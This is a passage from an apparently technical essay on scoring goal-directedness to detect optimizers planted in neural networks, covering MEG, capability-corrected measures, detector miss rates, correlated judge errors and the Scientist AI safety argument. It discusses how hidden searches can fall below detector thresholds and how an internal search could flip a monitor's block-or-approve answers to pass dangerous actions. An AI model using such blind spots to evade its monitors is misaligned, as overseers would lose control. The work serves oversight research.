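MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and on 30 percent of moves the wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

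In one experiment they made the agent act at random in a growing fraction of decisions. This is the mixed policy from earlier, with random moves in place of habits, so the experiment effectively varies the search share in steps. For the unknown-goal scores, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior.

| Decisions made by the best policy | MEG for the true goal | MEG for an unknown goal |
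|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the choices become more random. The true goal scores much lower than the best-fitting one even when the optimizer makes 90 percent of the decisions, probably because the model assigns lower probability to severe mistakes than to minor ones. When an agent acts at random in a tenth of its decisions, those random steps are as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction. Accounting for them requires a low β, which makes the model underestimate how often the agent will move well. A fitted utility function can avoid this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. A planted optimizer that makes nine decisions in ten could therefore look only weakly goal-directed when experimenters score it against the objective they planted.

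In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by noting that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares regardless of how many others there are, so a narrower goal still predicts it well.

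With a one-square goal, the fitted utility function scored 34.3, while the true goal scored 37.8. The fitting procedure can stop before it finds the best function, so scores for unknown goals are only lower bounds.

### Converting search share to MEG

The mouse makes it easy to convert a search share into MEG. Suppose that with probability λ the mouse searches for the cheese and moves towards it, and that otherwise it moves at random. It then moves towards the cheese with probability *p* = (1 + λ)/2. The best β reproduces *p* exactly, so

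MEG = ln 2 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

*H* is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability. MEG is also the average evidence per choice that the mouse pursues cheese rather than moving at random. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 (about 3) units of evidence, which gives the last column of the table.

| Search share λ | Moves towards the cheese | MEG | Choices needed for odds of 20 to 1, on average |
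|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.005 | About 600 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.02 | About 150 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.13 | 23 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.37 | 9 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 5 |

For small shares, MEG is roughly λ²/2, so halving the share quarters the score. MacDermott and colleagues' 80 percent mouse corresponds to a share of 60 percent.

The conversion holds only if the mouse moves at random when it is not searching. In the next table, the share stays at 20 percent, but the way the mouse moves when it is not searching changes.

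| What the habit does | Moves towards the cheese | Effective share | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Moves towards the cheese | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Moves away from the cheese | 20% | 20% | 0.19 |

MEG is highest for the mouse whose search changes nothing. With that mouse's habit, MEG stays at 0.69 for every λ, including zero. The mouse that usually moves away from the cheese scores the same as one that moves towards it 80 percent of the time, because a goal of avoiding cheese would predict the first mouse's choices as well as a goal of reaching cheese would predict the second's.

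### Converting search depth to MEG

In the earlier choice between a small immediate reward on the left and a larger delayed one on the right, a planner of depth *d* goes right in *d*/8 of cases. Suppose experimenters score the planner against total reward. Going right always earns 3 points and going left 1, so the model π<sub>β</sub> goes right with the same probability whatever the delay. The best fit matches the planner's overall rate of *d*/8, which gives a MEG of ln 2 − *H*(*d*/8).

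| Search depth | Goes right | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

MEG falls and then rises as the search deepens. A planner of depth 1 goes left seven times in eight, as someone trying to earn as little as possible usually would, so a negative β predicts it well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the worst possible policy scores as high on MEG as the best. They suggest a signed version that is negative whenever the policy earns less than random choices would. Random choices earn 2 points on average here, and the planner earns 1 + *d*/4, so the sign changes at depth 4.

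The difference matters for a response curve. Suppose the networks in the invented trial had played this game. The fitted curve gives a hit rate of 32 percent at depth 2 and about 88 percent at depth 6, but both depths have an unsigned MEG of 0.13. A graph of hit rate against unsigned MEG would show two very different hit rates at the same score.

Signed MEG restores the order but is still misleading. It makes the one-step planner appear to avoid reward, when the planner's search doesn't reach most of it. It gives the four-step planner the same score as a coin toss, although that planner chose every action by search.

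The trouble comes from scoring the planner against a goal it does not have. A planner of depth *d* maximises the reward it can collect within *d* steps, and planners of every depth reach 0.69 when scored against that goal. Testers could therefore estimate a planner's depth by trying different horizons and choosing the one with the highest score. The four-step planner, for example, scores 0.36 for reward within three steps, 0.69 within four and 0.25 within five.

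MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of a system's influence on next week passes through tomorrow's state, some goal about tomorrow predicts its choices at least as well as any goal about next week. A tester who tests only for goals about tomorrow may therefore detect that the system pursues a goal, but not how far ahead it plans.

### A lookup table gets the same score

All these scores depend only on the choices a system makes in the situations it meets, not on its internals. A table with the instruction "go right if the delay is at most 4" gets the same score as the four-step planner at every horizon. Anna and Ben would also get equal scores. If matched controls copy the planted networks' behavior perfectly, a detector based on MEG will flag the same fraction of both, so its hit rate will equal its false alarm rate.

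MEG can still help experimenters build those controls. If a planted network and its control have clearly different scores, their behaviour doesn't match, and a detector might respond to that difference in behaviour. Experimenters should calculate both scores on the same situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

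More varied tests of behaviour reveal more about an agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at goals with long enough horizons, an accurate model of its environment can be recovered from its policy, and that longer horizons allow a more accurate model. The guarantee does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, so behaviour may reveal least about the shallowest planted searches. Even for a deep planner, the recovered model would not show that the agent searches, because a table of the same choices would yield the same model.

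Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's choices. A planner and its copy might behave differently in a new environment, as Anna and Ben would if the rules changed.

### Agents and devices

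Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent. In their terms, a device follows a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid containing four balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds still strongly favoured an agent, since no simple rule would have taken it there. The odds favoured a device when the triangle ran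 in circles or turned at walls.

The answer also depended on what the observer thought agents could do. On one path, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The triangle counted as an agent if the calculation allowed agents to switch goals, but if switching was not allowed, a device explained the path better. A planted optimizer that changes its objective after a trigger could raise the same difficulty.

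In the left-or-right choice, the calculation gives the same odds of an agent for every search depth from 1 to 8, and for a table that copies the planner. With eight possible delays, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible tables of instructions. If a device is equally likely to follow any of them, each has a probability of 1/256. If an agent is equally likely to maximise reward within any horizon from one to eight steps, each of its eight possible policies has a probability of 1/8. Someone who sees the four-step planner face every delay once should therefore put the odds of an agent at 256/8, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97 percent.

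Orseau and colleagues accept that systems without search can count as agents. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without the program's tree search. Describing the network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is short. A detector that flagged the network because of this shorter description would be raising a false alarm under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search.

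Xu and Rivera use a similar ratio as their definition of goal-directedness. They describe three ways to generate policies: pick one at random, pick a random reward function and find a nearly optimal policy for it, or do the same with rewards in only a few states. The goal-directedness of a policy π is how much more likely a more goal-directed method is to produce it than a less goal-directed one. For the first two methods,

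*G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, but if both methods are equally likely beforehand, *G* equals *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that π came from a random reward. A classifier can learn to estimate *q*, and an estimate of 0.9 gives a *G* of 9. This form of the measure again gives a planner and its copy the same score. The version for language models uses activations, so it could in principle distinguish the two if it responds to search and not just to traces of the training method.

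### Systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. The paper criticizes Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does. That approach might class a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe, even though the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

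In another example, a mouse is between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the opposite way on 25 percent of moves. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. A mouse that plans and a mouse with a fixed habit of going right behave identically here, and both have the maximum MEG. If the cheese is instead usually on the left and both mice can find this out, the planner changes direction, while the other mouse keeps going right and gets the cheese only 30 percent of the time.

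This test can distinguish some planted searches from controls when MEG cannot. It is similar to the moved-goal test and shares its limits. A large enough table could pass by including instructions for both situations, and a planted search could fail if it cannot learn about the change, as when its model of the world is fixed in its weights. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, because its policy no longer adapts. They regard the training process as the agent. A network with a planted search could therefore be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition but not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

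MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule that sets where the cheese appears, and that these labels can change whether the method finds an agent in the same situation. They also object that it gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG allows for degrees. They suggest combining the strengths of both approaches by also calculating MEG under changed conditions, but leave this to future work.

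### Correcting for capability

A system may do badly because it lacks ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance).

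A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its capabilities and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Researchers gave language models simulated blocks to measure and stack. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10 percent. It could measure each block as often as it liked. To find out what the model was capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the real model built shorter towers than the simulated builder, it was not using its full ability.

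Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, had a goal-directedness (GD) score below 1 on at least some tasks. They often took too few measurements when they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues found that GD was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance.

For planted optimizers, this measure depends on the share of decisions that use search but does not depend on search depth. In the left-or-right game, random choices earn 2 points on average, and searching eight steps ahead at every decision earns 3. A network that can search eight steps ahead but does so in only a fraction λ of its decisions, and otherwise chooses at random, earns 3λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + λ points on average, so its GD is λ. A network that searches at every decision but only six steps ahead earns 2.5 points. If testers count that as the most a six-step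 planner can earn, its GD is 1. Reducing search depth lowers the network's capability, and the correction for capability removes that effect from the score.

GD therefore gives 0.2 for a search share of 20 percent, while MEG gives 0.02. GD matches the share only when the rest of the behaviour is random. If habit makes the same choices as the search, GD is 1 and MEG is 0.69 at every share.

### The case against an objective measure

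In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They think a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard base part of their case on examples in which MEG seems to break down. If there is no cheese on the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random looks no different from one searching for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random moves are again as good as any. MEG is zero when there is no cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true but fairly harmless, since a score of zero means only that the mouse's choices provide no evidence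 of the goal. The black hole example also scores zero once the modeller specifies that both moves have the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard consider problems of this kind easy to address.

Their questions about what counts as the goal are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. Each description suggests a different utility function, and the results from one grid may fit them all equally well. With a second mouse, what each mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

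Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not settle the question. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. They also cite a study of mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task rather than the goal itself.

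They support the point about mechanisms with an experiment in which a classifier failed to tell from a network's raw weights which of two tasks the network had learned. Each task was to separate a different pair of randomly generated clusters of points. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but acknowledge that a different type of classifier might have succeeded.

The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for instance if two hidden units swap places, so raw weights are unusually hard to interpret. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. Activations can also be more informative than weights, and they clearly distinguished Sun and Toneva's sorting networks from the counting ones.

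Other researchers draw milder conclusions from similar premises. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. A measurement can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, since two people who agree on a frame will measure the same speed for a train. In response to the worry that goals are only interpretations, *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that a formal measure makes its interpretation explicit, as a list of candidate objectives. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism and respond by combining behavioural tests with probes, which lets them compare an agent's choices with its own apparent beliefs about the grid as well as with the true layout.

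Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they fit. For safety, they prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

### How far the objection reaches planted optimizers

A test with planted optimizers relies on a narrower claim than the one Rajcic and Søgaard attack. It requires a fact about how a network was built, such as that it calculates the value of each option four steps ahead and picks the highest. If experimenters compile that program into the weights, the fact does not depend on how anyone interprets the mouse or the robot. It would still be true if MEG were zero, or if an observer found it more convenient to call the network a device.

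Planting the optimizer also makes it easier to say exactly what the goal is. Suppose the robot on the grid always goes to the charger in the top right corner. Nobody can tell from this behaviour whether it is heading for the charger or for the corner. If its builder stored two coordinates in the weights, we can predict that the robot will go to the stored coordinates, even after someone moves the charger or changes the coordinates. Whether those coordinates mean "the charger" depends on where people keep the charger, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that part of the goal's meaning lies outside the network. The depth and share of the search don't depend on where the charger is.

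Their objection is stronger for plants whose construction is less certain, such as networks that learned by imitating a planner or the language model that Marks and colleagues trained to produce responses that reward models rate highly. Here the experimenters' description of the plant is itself an interpretation, so a detection threshold based on it is uncertain too.

The scales also depend partly on the experimenters' choices. They must decide what "explicit" means before they can find that a spread-out goal is less explicit than a stored one. Once they publish that definition, others can repeat the measurement and check the result.

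### Reporting the dose beside the score

No formal score can replace the dose, because very different planted systems can have the same score. The table shows four invented systems in the left-or-right game. Whenever search does not make the decision, the system goes left out of habit. The third system searches at random moments, and the fourth is a lookup table that copies the second.

| System | Search depth | Search share | Effective share | Signed MEG, total reward | MEG, best-fitting horizon |
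|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 (8 steps) |
| Shallow search | 4 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 (4 steps) |
| Occasional deep search | 8 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the shallow search | None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 (4 steps) |

Scoring against total reward does not distinguish the last three systems. Trying other horizons distinguishes the occasional search from the shallow one, but only the dose columns distinguish the shallow search from its copy.

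Experimenters should therefore state a detection threshold as a depth, a form of goal and a share, including the effective share, and report the formal score alongside it. To make the score useful elsewhere, they also need to report the goal they scored against, the outcomes that goal could refer to, how often each situation occurred and the highest possible score in that environment. With MEG, they should use the signed version or report whether the system did better than chance. With GD, they should explain how they estimated capability, since the method determines whether a shallow search counts as weak.

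## What a silent detector rules out

A detection threshold describes networks with a planted optimizer, but people usually run a detector on a network in which nobody has planted one. If the detector raises no alarm, they can use the response curve and Bayes' rule to work out how likely the network is to contain an optimizer anyway.

### From a response curve to a probability

The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that someone gave to an optimizer before running the detector. If the detector misses a fraction *m* of optimizers of a certain strength and has a false alarm rate of *f*, then

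P(optimizer | no alarm) = prior × *m* / [prior × *m* + (1 − prior) × (1 − *f*)].

Suppose the prior probability that a network contains an optimizer is 10 percent and the detector's false alarm rate is 5 percent. Of 1,000 such networks, 100 contain an optimizer and 900 do not, and the detector is silent on 855 of the 900. If it misses 10 percent of optimizers, it is also silent on 10 of the 100, so 10 of the 865 silent cases, or 1.2 percent, contain an optimizer. If it misses 80 percent, 80 of the 935 silent cases, or 8.6 percent, contain one, which is barely lower than the 10 percent prior.

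The table applies the same prior to the fitted curve from the invented trial.

| Search depth | Optimizers missed | Probability of an optimizer after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 68% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 27% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.7% |

Each row is calculated as if any optimizer in the network would have that depth, but nobody knows the depth in advance. If we spread the 10 percent evenly over the four depths, a clean result lowers the total to 5.3 percent, and searches of depth 1 or 2 account for 83 percent of what remains. If shallow searches are more likely to begin with, as *The Depth Ceiling* suggests, the total falls less. With priors of 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent, from shallowest to deepest, it falls to 6.9 percent.

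The miss rates are also estimates. The trial supports a hit rate of only about 85 percent at depth 8, so a cautious reader would use a miss rate of 15 percent, which raises the result from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. All these figures depend on the assumption that optimizers that arise in ordinary training resemble the planted ones, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that narrowly fine-tuned models carry artificially strong traces.

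### Detectors that miss the same networks

A second detector may catch what the first missed. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams of human auditors found the aim that Marks and colleagues planted, so a developer who hired only the fourth team would have received a false negative. But extra detectors help much less if they all fail on the same networks.

Suppose five detectors each miss 20 percent of planted networks, and together they raise a false alarm on 5 percent of controls. If their misses were independent, all five would miss 0.2<sup>5</sup> of planted networks, or about 3 in 10,000. Silence from all five would then lower the probability that a network contains an optimizer from 10 percent to 0.004 percent. If instead 15 percent of planted networks store the search in a form that none of the five can detect, silence from all five leaves a probability of at least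 1.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for a single detector with the same false alarm rate.

Language models that judge other models' work often share errors in this way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula used earlier to discount repeated inputs to one network gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

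Choosing more varied judges does not reliably solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even a unanimous verdict from ten judges carried only about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging system.

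An average catch rate can hide a blind spot that an auditor shares with the system it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an outside auditor who uses the same family of AI model as the system under audit. The auditor catches 90 percent of one class of fault but only 8.9 percent of each of three others. The average across the four classes is 29.2 percent, but an adversary who can choose the fault would be caught only 8.9 percent of the time. The paper derives these figures from its modeling assumptions, not from real audits.

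*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Experimenters can look for such errors directly by running every detector on the same networks with planted optimizers and using the fraction of networks that all the detectors miss at each dose as *m*. If the earlier predictions are right, extra thinking time, probes and edited plans would all miss a one-step search, so silence from all three would rule out little more than silence from one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) do not specify how independent their evidence is.

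### Harm below the threshold

An optimizer too weak to detect may still be dangerous, depending on how people use the network.

An outside program can deepen a shallow search by calling it many times. Suppose a network values a position by looking two steps ahead, and each position offers three moves. A program could try every sequence of four moves and use the network to value each of the 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 resulting positions. The combined system would search six steps ahead, but a detector that examined only the network would be testing a two-step search. If the network returned moves instead of values, repeated calls would produce a series of two-step choices, not a deeper search.

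A clean result for the network doesn't extend to every system that someone might build around it. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio explained that a program can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a goal. Such a program needs no search inside the network. The Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a defence against strategies that depend on memory. However, their design allows the surrounding program to include past queries in the context it supplies, which could restore some of that memory.

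A detector that recognises search only while it is running can miss a search that runs only in rare situations. If the tester never creates such a situation, the detector is silent as often as it is on a matched control, so *m* equals 1 − *f* and a clean result leaves a 10 percent prior unchanged. Accuracy can also fail in rare situations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

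A small effective share can also do great harm if the search changes high-stakes decisions. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 would cause serious damage, and an internal search changes five of the monitor's answers from "block" to "approve" or the reverse, an effective share of 0.05 percent. If the five changes fell at random, the expected number of dangerous actions affected would be 5 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.005. If the search instead used all five changes to approve dangerous actions that the monitor would have blocked, half of the dangerous actions would get through. Experimenters should therefore report the effective share for high-stakes decisions separately.

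### The smallest dose worth worrying about

Before the test, the people responsible for the network need to decide how weak an optimizer could be and still do unacceptable harm. They can work backwards from the harm, asking which wrong answers would cause it, how many it would take, and how far ahead a search would have to look to find them. They also need to allow for any outside program that will call the network. If they waited until they knew the detection threshold, they would be tempted to treat everything below it as harmless. The review of safety cases found that claims of being "no worse than" a baseline often lack quantitative thresholds.

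Suppose the smallest dose of concern is a four-step search with a stored goal that makes a quarter of the decisions. At that share, the invented boundary for a 90 percent hit rate was a search depth of 14.2, far deeper than this optimizer searches. The fitted formula gives a hit rate of 27 percent, so a clean result lowers a 10 percent prior probability that the network contains such an optimizer only to 7.9 percent. The developers would need a better detector or would have to restrict the network to uses in which such an optimizer could do no serious harm.

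They also have to decide how much probability is acceptable after a clean result. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 percent chance of "something going really, really bad" was too much for him. If any optimizer at the dose of concern would cause such a catastrophe, and the prior and false alarm rate are still 10 percent and 5 percent, the detector must miss fewer than 8.6 percent of plants at that dose to bring the probability below 1 percent. Testing 34 planted networks without a miss would establish this with 95 percent confidence. For a probability limit of 0.1 percent, experimenters would need 349.

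### What the Scientist AI argument proves

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for the Predictor also starts from a harmful event *H* that the designers choose, such as severe mental-health damage to many users of a chatbot. A guardrail withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by α or more.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers still raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub> over the whole deployment, compared with withholding every answer. The designers choose this residual-harm threshold in advance, as a value judgment. If *A*<sub>safe</sub> is ln 2, a Predictor could double the odds of harm, raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, without counting as dangerous. *A*<sub>safe</sub> limits harm rather than an optimizer's strength, so it could help set the dose of concern but cannot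 replace it.

The proof groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band. At every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

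In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous Predictor at most once in a million runs.

The hard part is showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous cases. They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They do not prove either expectation, and they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the argument a formal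 case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also requires an ideal Predictor to be safe when the guardrail screens its answers, because individually acceptable answers may add up to a larger harm. Suppose α is 0.05 and each of 300 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. The guardrail would release them all. If the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20.

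Bengio and colleagues use the chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors are. Serious harm might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

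If the errors have a common cause, as they seem to among the nine judges, the calculation greatly exaggerates how rare the coordinated pattern is. One internal search with a harmful aim could produce all 10,000 errors, so we need to know how rare such a search is. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern should be rare in every band, whether an optimizer or something else produces it. They concede that it might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions along which networks can vary widely with little effect on their loss.

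### Which dose matches coordinated underestimation

None of the scales used so far measures coordinated underestimation of harm. A network can underestimate harm even with a search depth of zero, and a deep search may never affect a harm estimate. Effective share comes closest, but experimenters would have to count only the answers that the guardrail relies on and where the search makes the harm estimate too low. They would also have to record which errors belong to the same harmful plan.

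For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible harmful plans, each of which has to pass 10 separate safety checks, and a Predictor wrongly passes 1,000 of the 10,000 checks, an error rate of 10 percent. If the errors are independent, each plan has a 0.1<sup>10</sup> chance of passing all its checks, and we would expect about one plan to succeed across ten million such Predictors. If the same 1,000 errors instead cover all 10 checks for 100 plans, all 100 succeed.

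Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggests another scale, which measures agency by how unlikely random choices are to achieve the same goal. In his example, about 1 in 100 moves in a game of Go is good enough, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win. Random play would succeed with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>, which is about 664 bits. The same calculation gives about 66,000 bits for the chatbot's 10,000 errors. This scale captures coordination but, like MEG, cannot distinguish a search from a lookup table.

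Bengio and colleagues also define a harm coordination dimension, *m*<sub>H</sub>, as the effective number of independent errors that must occur together to cause the harm. This number describes what the harm requires, so it could help set the dose of concern. To describe the Predictor itself, they use a score *v*. In their simplest case, a Predictor can err in *d* independent directions, *m*<sub>H</sub> of which matter for the harm, and *v* is the share of its total squared error that lies in those directions. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the average share is *u* = *m*<sub>H</sub>/*d*. For any *v* above *u*, the chance of a share of at least *v* is no more than

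exp(−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))]).

With 1,000 directions, of which 10 matter, the average share is 1 percent. The chance that the share reaches 10 percent is at most about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, but the upper limit on the chance that it reaches 2 percent is much weaker, at 14 percent. If slight coordination is enough to cause harm, the rarity argument is little reassurance. A detector may not help much either, since an optimizer that coordinates so few errors could easily be below its threshold.

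Experimenters could set this score at graded levels by planting a search that lowers a Predictor's harm estimates on a chosen number of linked queries. The matched control would make the same number of errors, of the same size, on unrelated queries. A harmless search for good explanations, which the Predictor may run when it answers a query, could also set off a detector, so experimenters would need controls that run this kind of search too.
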